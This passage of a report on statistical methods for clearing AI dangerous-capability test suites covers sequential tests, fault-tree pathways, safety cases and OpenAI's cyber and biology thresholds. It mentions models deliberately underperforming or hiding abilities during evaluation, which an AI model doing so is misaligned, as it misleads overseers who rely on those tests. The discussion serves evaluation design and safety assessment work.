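| Most dangerous task at 2% | 677 |
| All 40 tasks at 0% | 10,500 |
| All 40 tasks at 0.1% | 15,700 |
| 39 tasks at 0.1%, one at 0.8% | 27,600 |

In the last row, the best plan gives 44% of attempts to the one task near the threshold. The 15,700 is less than half of the fixed plan's 36,520 attempts, so there is room for improvement.

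The figure of 64 excludes the search, so it would be enough only for an evaluator who already knew which task to try. An evaluator who cycles through forty tasks will need about 800 attempts, on average, to get the first success on a task with a 5% success rate. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that any method that treats all the arms (here, tasks) alike must do some search, but their formula is too weak to give a useful number for forty tasks at a 5% error rate.

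An evaluator with several elicitation methods could treat each task-method pair as an arm. Five methods and forty tasks make 200 arms. If every arm has a true rate of 0.1%, clearing them all would take at least 79,000 attempts on average.

### Murphy Sampling

An evaluator should concentrate attempts on one task if the suite is dangerous and spread them over all tasks if it is harmless, but the evaluator doesn't know which it is. Kaufmann and colleagues solve this problem with a rule they named after Murphy's Law, which works as follows for a hazard suite.

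1. Start with a probability distribution for each task's success rate and update it after every attempt.
2. Assume that at least one task is at or above p0, however unlikely that looks by now.
3. Draw a random success rate for every task from the current distributions. If none of them reaches p0, discard the whole set and draw again until one does.
4. Make the next attempt at the task with the highest rate in that set.

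If a task is dangerous, its successes soon lead almost every draw to satisfy the assumption, so the evaluator discards very few. The most dangerous task then nearly always has the highest drawn rate, so it gets nearly all the attempts.

If every task is harmless, the assumption is false. A draw can then satisfy it only through a task that the data haven't yet ruled out as dangerous, so that task tends to get the next attempt. Suppose two tasks are left, one with 200 straight failures and the other with 100. If the evaluator initially considered all success rates equally likely, the task with fewer attempts has a 77% chance of being next. In the long run, the attempts converge to the proportions implied by the lower bound.

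Each simpler rule works well in only one of the two cases. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is the same procedure without the assumption of danger. In a harmless suite, it spends most of its attempts on the task with the highest rate and too few on the others. Always picking the task with the highest upper confidence limit clears harmless suites efficiently, but it wastes attempts on the other tasks when one is dangerous.

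Kaufmann and colleagues compared these rules in simulations. With ten arms spread evenly across both sides of the threshold, Murphy Sampling needed fewer samples than the confidence-limit rule. With five arms all on the safe side, Murphy Sampling and the confidence-limit rule did about equally well, and Thompson sampling did far worse. But the simulated outcomes were normally distributed, and rare successes are much less informative.

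Murphy Sampling only chooses the next task, so the evaluator needs a separate rule for stopping. In the simplest rule that Kaufmann and colleagues use, each task has a confidence interval that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. The evaluator declares danger once any interval lies entirely above p0, and clears the suite once they all lie entirely below it. As with fixed tests, only declaring danger needs a correction for the number of tasks. The limit on the chance of a wrong verdict holds however the evaluator picks the tasks, though a poor choice wastes attempts.

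With the limits they prove, this guarantee requires about 1,800 straight failures before a task's interval falls below 1%, compared with 299 in a single planned test. None of the verdicts in their main simulations was wrong, and they conclude that the limits are still quite conservative.

### A grey zone

Much of the difficulty comes from rates close to the threshold, and evaluators can avoid it by accepting either answer there. *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) uses two thresholds. An arm is bad if its average loss is at or above the upper threshold and good if it is below the lower one. Between them, either verdict is acceptable. One application is cancer diagnosis with a laser technique that takes 1 to 10 seconds per point on images of 10,000 to 40,000 points. Finding one cancerous area is enough for a diagnosis, but a healthy result requires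 checking every area.

For a hazard suite, the upper threshold could be p0 = 1% and the lower one 0.1%. The evaluator then has to distinguish a dangerous task from one at 0.1% rather than from one just under 1%. This reduces the minimum average number of attempts for a task at 5% from 64 to 18. For a task at exactly 1%, the minimum average is 188, whereas no number of attempts would be enough without the grey zone between the thresholds.

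Tabata and colleagues' algorithm tries the arm that currently looks worst, drops each arm it clears, and stops when it declares one bad. It allows an error of δ when clearing an arm but only δ/K when declaring one bad. In their simulations, the algorithm reached a decision on arms near the middle of the grey zone about twice as fast with these unequal limits as with the conventional equal ones.

But their limits work badly for rare successes, because they come from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers any outcome between 0 and 1 and doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. With forty tasks and thresholds of 0.1% and 1%, the evaluator would need about 81,000 straight failures to clear one task.

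### Weighing the evidence after every attempt

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), an older method, suits rare successes much better. According to *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), Wald introduced the test in 1945 and proved it optimal for choosing between two exact hypotheses. In 1959, Chernoff extended the theory to cases where the experimenter also chooses which experiment to run next. AI researchers now use the test for other purposes too. *ConSol* (2025) uses it to stop sampling repeated answers from a language model once one answer is clearly the most common.

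For each hazard task, the evaluator tracks the probability of the results so far if the success rate is 0.1%, divided by their probability if it is 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. The evaluator clears the task when the ratio reaches 20. A task with a success rate at or above the 1% threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever being cleared, even if the evaluator checks after every attempt.

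The evaluator clears a task after 332 straight failures, and each success adds 255 attempts to that requirement. Repeated checks against ordinary single-test limits are unsafe because the first success raises the required number of attempts only from 299 to 473, which is too small an increase.

The evaluator can also stop when the ratio falls to 1/800, for example after four successes in 283 attempts. The 800 is 20 × 40, because this verdict does need a correction for the number of tasks. A task with a success rate of 0.1% has at most a 0.125% chance of ending this way, so the power to clear all forty is at least 95%.

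At a true rate of 0.1%, the test takes about 445 attempts per task on average, or 17,800 for the suite. That is about half what the fixed plan needs for 91% power, and not far above the theoretical minimum of 15,700. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a saving of up to 40%, also from an SPRT.

The sequential test saves more attempts in a larger suite. For a single task, its average of 445 attempts is hardly an improvement on a fixed test of 473, which already has 92% power. In a suite of forty, the fixed test has to be long enough for the task with the unluckiest results, and every other task gets the same number of attempts. The sequential test gives extra attempts only to the tasks with stray successes.

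It does poorly in the grey zone. A task with a true rate of 0.5% is below the danger threshold, but the evaluator would clear it a little less than half the time. When the ratio falls to 1/800, the evaluator should therefore record the task as "not cleared" rather than "dangerous", unless a separate test shows that its rate exceeds 1%.

### Finding the dangerous task

When each task has its own test, the order of attempts doesn't change how many are needed to clear a harmless suite, because every task has to reach its limit. Order matters only when a task is dangerous, so the evaluator loses nothing by giving the next attempt to whichever task looks most dangerous.

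Suppose one task has a true success rate of 5% and the other 39 have rates of 0.1%. An evaluator who cycles through all 40 tasks will need about 3,000 attempts before the dangerous task's ratio falls to 1/800. An evaluator who stays with a task after a success, and moves on if its observed rate drops below 1%, will need only about 1,000. Most of those attempts go to finding the dangerous task, and the evaluator can find it sooner by starting with the tasks where experts consider success most likely.

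The evaluator also needs to know which task is dangerous, for example to check that task's scoring program for errors or to design a safeguard. Li and Cheung (2025), in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, study this version of the problem, where the answer must be one arm above the threshold, or "None". They point out that the algorithm of Kaufmann and colleagues doesn't name an arm.

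Their own algorithm first explores all the arms with a loose error limit until one looks good enough, then tests that arm alone with a strict limit. If the arm doesn't pass within a set number of samples, the algorithm goes back to exploring with a tighter limit. It returns "None" only after exploring with a limit stricter than a third of the permitted error.

The confirming stage uses only new samples. This matters for hazard tasks too, because a task is selected for confirmation based on its earlier successes, some of which may have been luck.

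Li and Cheung also prove a lower bound that includes the search. Its search term sums a quantity over the arms below the threshold and divides the total by the number of arms above it. Similarly, in a hazard suite, if four of the forty tasks have success rates of 5%, the first success on one of them comes after about 200 attempts on average, compared with 800 if only one task does.

### Pooling evidence across tasks

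An evaluator who only wants to know whether any danger exists can combine evidence from all the tasks. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) do this with imaginary bets in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*. In a hazard suite, a gambler would start with a stake of 1 on each task and bet on success, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were exactly 1%. On a harmless task, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A large stake is therefore evidence of danger. For example, a gambler who expects a success rate of 5% could bet so that each success multiplies the stake by 5 and each failure shrinks it by about 4%.

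The evaluator can combine the forty stakes in several ways. The table shows, ignoring constant factors, how the guaranteed limits on the average waiting time grow when the number of tasks (K) is large and the permitted error (alpha) is small. Time is measured in rounds of one attempt at every task.

| Combined evidence | Declare danger when it reaches | Rounds if one task is dangerous | Rounds if all are dangerous |
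|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stake | K/alpha | ln(1/alpha) + ln K | ln(1/alpha) + ln K |
| Average stake | 1/alpha | ln(1/alpha) + ln K | ln(1/alpha) |
| Product of all stakes | 1/alpha | ln(1/alpha) + K ln K | ln(1/alpha) / K |
| Half the average plus half the product | 1/alpha | ln(1/alpha) + ln K | ln(1/alpha) / K |

Using the largest stake is equivalent to Bonferroni's method. Using the average is never slower, because if one of forty stakes reaches 800, their average is at least 20.

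The product, which requires independent results, is fast when every task is dangerous, typically taking about two rounds if all forty have success rates of 5%. But if only one task has that rate and the rest are at 0.1%, the stakes on the 39 harmless tasks each shrink by about 4% in most rounds. The product then typically shrinks by more than three quarters per round, despite the growing stake on the dangerous task. Mixing the average and the product does nearly as well as the better of the two in either case, but reduces the evidence by a factor of two.

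Bharti and colleagues tested these methods on 250 simulated data streams. When very few streams were abnormal, the largest stake and the average raised the alarm quickly, while the product still hadn't raised it after 1,000 rounds. When 30% were abnormal, all the methods took about equally long. When 75% were abnormal, the product and the mixture needed at most about 50 rounds, and the other two took longer.

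They found the same pattern with a medical AI model that made biased predictions on eight of ten kinds of image. The product and the mixture detected the problem first. After the researchers corrected the predictions for every kind except colon endoscopy, the largest stake and the average detected the remaining bias fastest. The any-pathway rule is mostly for situations like the second case, where the danger may be confined to a single task, so a mixture is a sensible choice and the product alone is a bad one.

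None of these methods can clear a suite. They test the hypothesis that every task is harmless, and rejecting it shows only that at least one is dangerous. To clear the suite, the gambler has to bet on failure instead and build up a large stake against each task being dangerous, so the result depends on the smallest stake. If 39 stakes have reached 1,000 and the last is still at 1, the average is about 975 and the product is 10^117, but the evaluator has no net evidence that the last task is harmless.

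*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* proves a general version of this limit for independent streams. Pooling several active streams can multiply how fast evidence builds up that at least one of them is active. For a claim about one particular stream, pooling can remove the penalty for testing many streams, but it can't add information to that stream's own data. Clearing a suite involves only claims about particular tasks, and it carries no such penalty.

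### Stopping when the estimate is precise

AISI's optstop pools evidence differently, by assuming that tasks in the same group have related success rates. It was built to make ordinary evaluations cheaper. Pilditch describes two stopping rules, which the tool applies to both individual test items and groups of items.

The precision rule stops data collection when the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true success rate, is narrow enough. The default is a 97% interval, which had to be less than five percentage points wide in the tests. If reaching the required width would take too long, the stabilisation rule stops collection when more data barely narrow the interval. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, so a five-point limit effectively becomes a one-point limit. It also requires stronger evidence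 that the interval has stabilised.

Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten repetitions per item. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, and the scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average. For pass-fail scoring, which most hazard tasks use, the savings were 59% to 84%.

These savings are weak evidence about hazard suites, because the lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so optstop's extra caution below 1% never applied. Pilditch tested that caution separately on simulated data with an actual success rate of 0.65%. Without it, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, while with it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

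But in that simulation the caution applied whenever the estimate was below 10%, while the default in the released version is 1%. At that default, it wouldn't have applied to an estimate of 2.7%, so the tool would presumably have stopped after 120 trials anyway.

A more basic problem is that the any-pathway question depends on which side of p0 the rate is on, and a precise estimate may not show this. An interval from 0% to 4.9% is narrow enough for the precision rule but leaves open whether the rate is above 1%. An interval from 20% to 40% is too wide for the rule, although it already shows that the task is dangerous. Pilditch recommends precision rules for describing how well a model performs, but says that rules based on inference are better suited to deciding between hypotheses specified in advance.

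Grouping items also causes a problem, because optstop stops testing a whole group once the group's average is precise enough, even if it hasn't tried some of the items. In the three settings with continuous scores, it would have stopped after 54 to 142 trials, leaving at least 58 of the 200 items untried. That is fine for estimating an average, but in a hazard suite one of the untried items could be the dangerous task.

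The statistical model behind the estimates also pulls each task's success rate towards the group average, most strongly for tasks with few attempts. This makes ordinary estimates more stable, but it can make a task with one or two successes look less dangerous if the AI model has failed every other task in the group. The intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

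An evaluator can avoid the grouping problems by making each hazard task its own group. They can then use optstop to describe how well the model does on the tasks it sometimes completes. To clear the other tasks, they need a test against p0, such as the SPRT.

AISI suggests trying optstop on a completed evaluation and then in shadow mode before letting it stop a live one. In shadow mode, the evaluation runs to the end while optstop records where it would have stopped. For a hazard suite, this would also show whether the model's only success on some task came after that point.

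## Which tasks must be cleared, and what can a cleared suite miss?

The calculations so far count success on any one hazard task as danger. That is right if each task is a complete route to harm, but most are only steps along one. A model that can find a flaw in a server but not exploit it is little use to an attacker who can't exploit it either. The any-pathway rule therefore applies to whole pathways rather than single tasks, because an attacker needs every step in a pathway.

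### Any pathway, but every step

Safety engineers draw this kind of logic as a fault tree. The first large-scale use was a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The event to be avoided is at the top, and gates connect it to more basic events below. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) defines the two main gates. The output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. For a dangerous capability, the top event is the harm and the basic events are steps that the model can do, so a failure in the tree is a success by the model.

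Here is an abstract example with three pathways and six steps.

| Pathway | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, C and D |
| 2 | A, B and E |
| 3 | B and F |

The capability is present if (A and C and D) or (A and B and E) or (B and F). Steps A and B each lie on two pathways. (By the definitions in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025), sharing of this kind means that a fault tree needn't be a tree in the mathematical sense.)

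Engineers call the smallest combinations that cause the top event minimal cut sets. Here, these are the three pathways. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest using them to choose which scenarios to quantify and mitigate first. An evaluator can also use them to choose which steps to clear. Clearing a step rules out every pathway that needs it, so the evaluator wants the set of steps that takes the least effort to clear and includes at least one step from every pathway.

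No single step is on all three pathways, but A and B together cover all three, as do A and F, B and C, or B and D. If the true success rate on every step is 0.1% and the threshold is 1%, clearing all six steps with at least 80% power takes 3,768 attempts, or 628 per step with up to two successes allowed on each. Clearing two steps takes 946 attempts.

The bigger gain is that the evaluator can clear models that would otherwise look dangerous. For example, a model might always succeed on C, D, E and F but never on A or B. It succeeds on four of the six tasks but can't complete any pathway, because each one includes A or B.

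Berger's argument still limits false clearance to 5%, for any number of pathways, if the evaluator names in advance the steps it will rely on. If a pathway is open, the model can do all its steps, including at least one that the evaluator relied on. The evaluator can then clear the capability only by wrongly clearing that step, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The 5% error rate doesn't hold if the evaluator chooses the steps after seeing the results. Suppose the evaluator tests all six steps at 5% each and clears the capability if every pathway contains at least one step that passed. If A, C and D are exactly at the threshold and the other steps are harmless, there are three chances to close pathway 1 by mistake, and the error rate rises to about 14%. To bring it back to 5%, the evaluator has to test each step on that pathway at 1.67%, which takes 408 straight failures instead of 299.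 The evaluator therefore has to correct for the number of ways to close the same pathway, but not for the number of pathways.

A 1% threshold on a step also limits the whole pathway, because the model can't complete a pathway more often than it completes the hardest step. This holds only if the test starts from where the earlier steps would have ended. Otherwise the model may fail only because it lacks something a real attacker would already have.

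Testing only complete pathways would be less cautious. If the model succeeds 20% of the time at each of three independent steps, it completes all three in a row only 0.8% of the time. But an attacker who can keep each finished step and retry the next needs only about 15 single-step attempts on average.

### What rests on a shared step

Clearing a shared step saves effort because several pathways depend on it, but an error there can reopen several at once. Suppose B's true success rate is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Clearing B would then take about 2,400 attempts, so clearing A and F would take less effort than clearing A and B. But only A would then close pathways 1 and 2, so an error on A would reopen both, whereas with A and B it would reopen only pathway 1.

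For more protection, the evaluator can require two cleared steps on every pathway. In the example, this takes four steps, such as A, B, C and F, and 2,512 attempts. A false clearance then requires two wrong results on the same pathway, which has at most a 0.25% chance if the errors are independent, though they may not be. Jackson and colleagues point out that most risk models assume independence without good reason, since an AI model useful for writing malware is probably also useful for hiding it. Similarly, a model that is better than expected at A may also be better than expected at C.

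The necessary steps also depend on the attacker. A group that can do A without help needs the model only for the other steps. For that group, pathway 1 consists of C and D, so clearing A and B leaves it open. The evaluator would have to clear B and C, for example, or keep a separate list of pathways for each kind of attacker.

### Harmful acts, necessary steps and proxies

What a success means depends on how the task relates to the harm.

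| Task | If the model succeeds | If the evaluator clears the task |
|---|---|---|
| A whole harmful act in a safe simulation | The capability is present | That route is closed |
| A necessary step | One obstacle is gone, but others may remain | Every pathway through that step is closed |
| A proxy | The real ability is more likely | The real ability is less likely |

AISI's simulated network attack, which has 32 milestones, comes close to a whole harmful act. Finding a flaw is a necessary step towards exploiting it. A hacking puzzle is usually a proxy, because no attacker needs to solve that particular puzzle. Declaring danger after success on any one task makes sense only when each task is a whole harmful act.

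Clearing a proxy task can also mislead. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that failure on a proxy supports a strong safety claim only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. If the model could do the dangerous task another way, the argument fails. Kaur compares proxies to surrogate endpoints in medicine, such as blood pressure, which stands in for strokes. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome that matters in the patients concerned.

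An imperfect proxy sets a minimum error rate. Suppose that one in ten models capable of the real step would always fail the proxy, perhaps because they can't handle the puzzle's format, and that each of the other nine has a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared. The overall chance of falsely clearing a capable model is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. More attempts can remove the 4.5% contributed by the nine, but not the 10% contributed by the model that always fails.

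### A template for arguing that a model can't do it

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how such tasks fit into a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The template, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, is for an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model couldn't do unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

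The template starts from the claim that the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down by risk model. Each risk model combines a type of attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the main example, the AI model helps someone with no security expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Evaluators then choose proxy tasks for each risk model, decide how to test the AI model on them and run the tests.

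The argument has to rule out every risk model it lists, but the risk model in the example is a pathway that requires every step. One set of puzzles tests discovering flaws and another tests exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues consider the puzzles adequate if falling short on either set implies that the risk model is of no concern. The standard is a comparison with people rather than a fixed success rate, and under it the model must not raise a non-expert's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

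Developers can concentrate on the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities, on the grounds that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This can save even more work than a covering set of steps, but it assumes that tasks rank in much the same order of difficulty for models as for people. There is some reason to doubt this, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though they are better overall.

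Goemans and colleagues also say their argument could fail because evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. Evaluators have more reason to do this when they need only one cleared step per pathway, because a single unfairly hard test could close several pathways. AISI's summary of the template, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, adds that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's results approach the thresholds. Small doubts about the proxies or the thresholds could then change the conclusion.

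### When all the tests are wrong together

Correcting for the number of tasks protects against bad luck on separate tests. It can't fix elicitation that is too weak on every task.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the forty tasks are either all dangerous or all harmless, with an 87% chance that they are dangerous. If the tests are independent, a cleared suite carries practically no risk. But if there is also a 10% chance that the elicitation is too weak to succeed on any of the tasks, all forty tests can miss the danger together. The chance that the tasks in a cleared suite are dangerous is then about 40%, whether the evaluator requires 299 straight failures per task or 666.

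Fixed token budgets are a well-documented weakness of this kind. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. The table shows the average gains for six models on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
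| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A low token budget therefore has little effect on measured capability for some tasks but lowers it a lot for others. Cyber tasks are among the sensitive ones. On AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

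The shortfall is greater for newer models. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A suite with last year's token limit can therefore wrongly clear a new model on many tasks at once, and the model runs out of tokens first on the longest tasks.

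Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when elicitation can set an upper limit on what a model might do. The evaluator needs a "bounding adversary" at least as dangerous as the possible attackers it stands in for. For human attackers, this mainly means comparing labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. But no team can stand in for everyone who will publish better methods in the coming years, so the evaluator has to repeat the tests as methods improve. Repeating them helps only if the developer still controls the model and can respond.

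The model's habits can also hide its abilities. It may imitate how people do a task when another approach would suit it better, avoid tasks that seem harmful, or underperform deliberately. Further training often removes such habits, but Redwood Research warns that training may not remove rare ones because they hardly affect average performance. In a hazard suite, one such habit could hide the only open pathway.

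### Pathways that nobody listed

A suite can also miss a pathway that nobody thought of. Suppose attackers find a fourth pathway in the earlier example that needs only C, D and E. Clearing only the covering set of A and B leaves it open. Clearing all six steps would have closed it, along with any other new pathway that uses at least one of those steps. Neither approach closes a pathway made entirely of steps that nobody has listed.

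A step is necessary only if no pathway avoids it, which is hard to establish. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report that many current risk models may in effect give only lower bounds on risk because they leave out scenarios. There are no objective criteria for when a list of scenarios is complete enough. Even in cybersecurity, which has well-developed catalogues of attack methods, coverage is only partial.

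Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to catch new kinds of cyberattack, rather than trying to list them in advance. They pair this with plans for revising the safety case and taking the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a model. A developer can't withdraw a model that it has released for anyone to download.

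### The dispute over upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough testing can't solve these problems under current methods. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was good enough. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type, but with a new scaffold it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. A model that lacks one component of a dangerous skill might also learn it from material it sees during the task.

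*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

The reply is that evaluations can set an upper bound if evaluators state the assumptions behind it. Barnett and Thiergart themselves name the main assumptions: the list of threats is complete, a model must succeed on the proxies to cause the harm, and the elicitation was adequate. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

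They also make a partial exception for misuse. To assess what human attackers could do with an existing model, evaluators need to be better at elicitation than the attackers, but they don't have to find everything the model can do. Evaluators may have an advantage, such as access to fine-tuning or to a version of the model without safety training. But they lose that advantage if attackers steal the model, and it helps little in assessing what a model could do on its own.

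Kaur shows how much a failed testing campaign lowers the odds that a model has a capability under such assumptions. Suppose a campaign would report success on 90% of models that have the capability and falsely report success on 10% of those that don't. If it fails on a new model, the odds that the model has the capability fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign would instead falsely report success on 85% of models without the capability, a failure reduces the odds by only a third.

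Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can justify a figure like the 90%. Redwood Research describes one way to estimate it: researchers deliberately make a model hide an ability, then check whether elicitation recovers it. If elicitation succeeded on all of 20 such models, the recovery rate would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. But abilities that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to recover than ones that stay hidden for other reasons, and researchers may be unable to build a suitable test for abilities that no human has. An upper bound is therefore most defensible for misuse by attackers with limited resources and least defensible for models that act on their own.

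### Evidence that would strengthen a clearance

Evaluators can develop elicitation methods on some tasks and test them on held-out ones. If a method works equally well on the held-out tasks, it probably isn't tailored to particular tasks, and its failures elsewhere are more informative. This check is weak when there are few tasks. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. A model that underperforms on only one of the test tasks could still go unnoticed.

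The same idea works for pathways. A second team can list pathways without seeing the first list, and the evaluator can check whether each new pathway includes a cleared step. Even if all of 20 new pathways do, up to 14% of similar pathways could still include none.

The overlap between the lists can also be used to estimate how many pathways both teams missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one team lists 12 pathways, the other lists 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15, of which the teams have found 14. If only 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, with 12 still missing. Experts who have read the same papers will tend to list the same pathways, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

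Independent teams can also check the elicitation itself. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran their own private cyber tasks with larger budgets and found substantial gains, so the budget effect is less likely to be a quirk of one suite. If two teams each have a 10% chance of missing a capability and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If they rely on the same published methods, that chance could be close to 10%.

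If success is still rising with effort when testing stops, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. But running out of tokens isn't enough to show that a larger budget would help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly reached its token limit but hardly improved when the limit was much higher.

A flat curve can also mislead. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on turns. Hazard suites also need a separate curve for each task, because an average can hide progress on a single one. Even then, a task with no successes has a flat curve at zero, so evaluators should plot partial progress where they can. On AISI's 32-milestone attack, an older and a newer model both levelled off, the older one at a low level and the newer one with most of the milestones completed.

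Elicitation effort includes engineering time as well as tokens. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much it would rise with further engineering work. Evaluators could also plot success against days of engineering, since a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 5% to 71%.

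## Which rules do AI developers apply to their suites?

Developers mostly define their danger thresholds in words rather than success rates, so whether a model crosses one depends heavily on words such as "either", "all" and "many". OpenAI and Anthropic both combine "any" and "all" conditions and leave much of the decision to judgment. Neither uses a plain any-pathway rule, which would have led to a different conclusion for some of their published results.

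### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and a model needs to meet only one. To meet the exploit condition, a model must find unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, all without human help. To meet the attack condition, it must devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

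The rule therefore joins its conditions with an OR, but the requirements within a condition work more like an AND. The wording also leaves unclear whether a model must exploit flaws of every severity level within each system or only across many systems. For example, a model that can exploit minor flaws in ten systems and severe flaws in ten others might qualify under the second reading but not the first. Read literally, the exploit condition would also exclude a model that found only the most severe flaws, which surely nobody intends.

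"Many" could be part of a statistical test if it were defined as a number. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 systems, and "many" means at least five. To conclude that the model can exploit fewer than five, the evaluator has to clear 16 systems, because clearing 15 would leave five in doubt. If the evaluator names the 16 in advance, each test can use the full 5% error rate, since a model that can exploit five of the 20 can exploit at least one of those 16. If the evaluator picks the 16 after seeing the results, any of the five exploitable systems could be wrongly cleared, so each test has to use a 1% error rate. With a danger threshold of 1%, clearing a system takes 459 straight failures at the 1% error rate, compared with 299 at 5%.

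OpenAI did not use such a count to reach its verdict on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into exploits. The model may have relied partly on memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

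OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system to attack. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took at most 12 hours.

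Two hardened systems are too few to count as "many". The security company Irregular provided broader evidence from 226 challenges on real software and hardware, of which Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI weighed all this evidence and concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Its plain-language summary of the verdict matches the exploit condition, except that it leaves out "all severity levels".

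An any-pathway rule applied to the same tests would have flagged Sol as well. Besides its 34 successes with Irregular, Sol solved one of 22 challenges in an internal test in which all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI rated Sol only High, and whether that was too lenient depends on the harm. One of OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios is an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, which requires success on only one system. But success on many systems is better evidence of a general ability than one lucky find in a weak system, and a High rating already brings safeguards.

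OpenAI also acted before it reached a verdict. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out a Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's agentic work. It didn't judge the threshold met until 1 September. In the meantime it treated an undecided result as dangerous, as in a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous.

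### Three of four tests, and none of four

For biology, OpenAI compares the model's score on each test with an "indicative threshold", usually based on how well human experts do. It used four tests of laboratory knowledge to decide whether Astra rates as High, meaning it could help novices create known threats.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
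| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treats the model as High. A rule that required all four scores to be above their thresholds would not have classified the model as High. The result doesn't show whether one or two scores above their thresholds would also have been enough for that classification.

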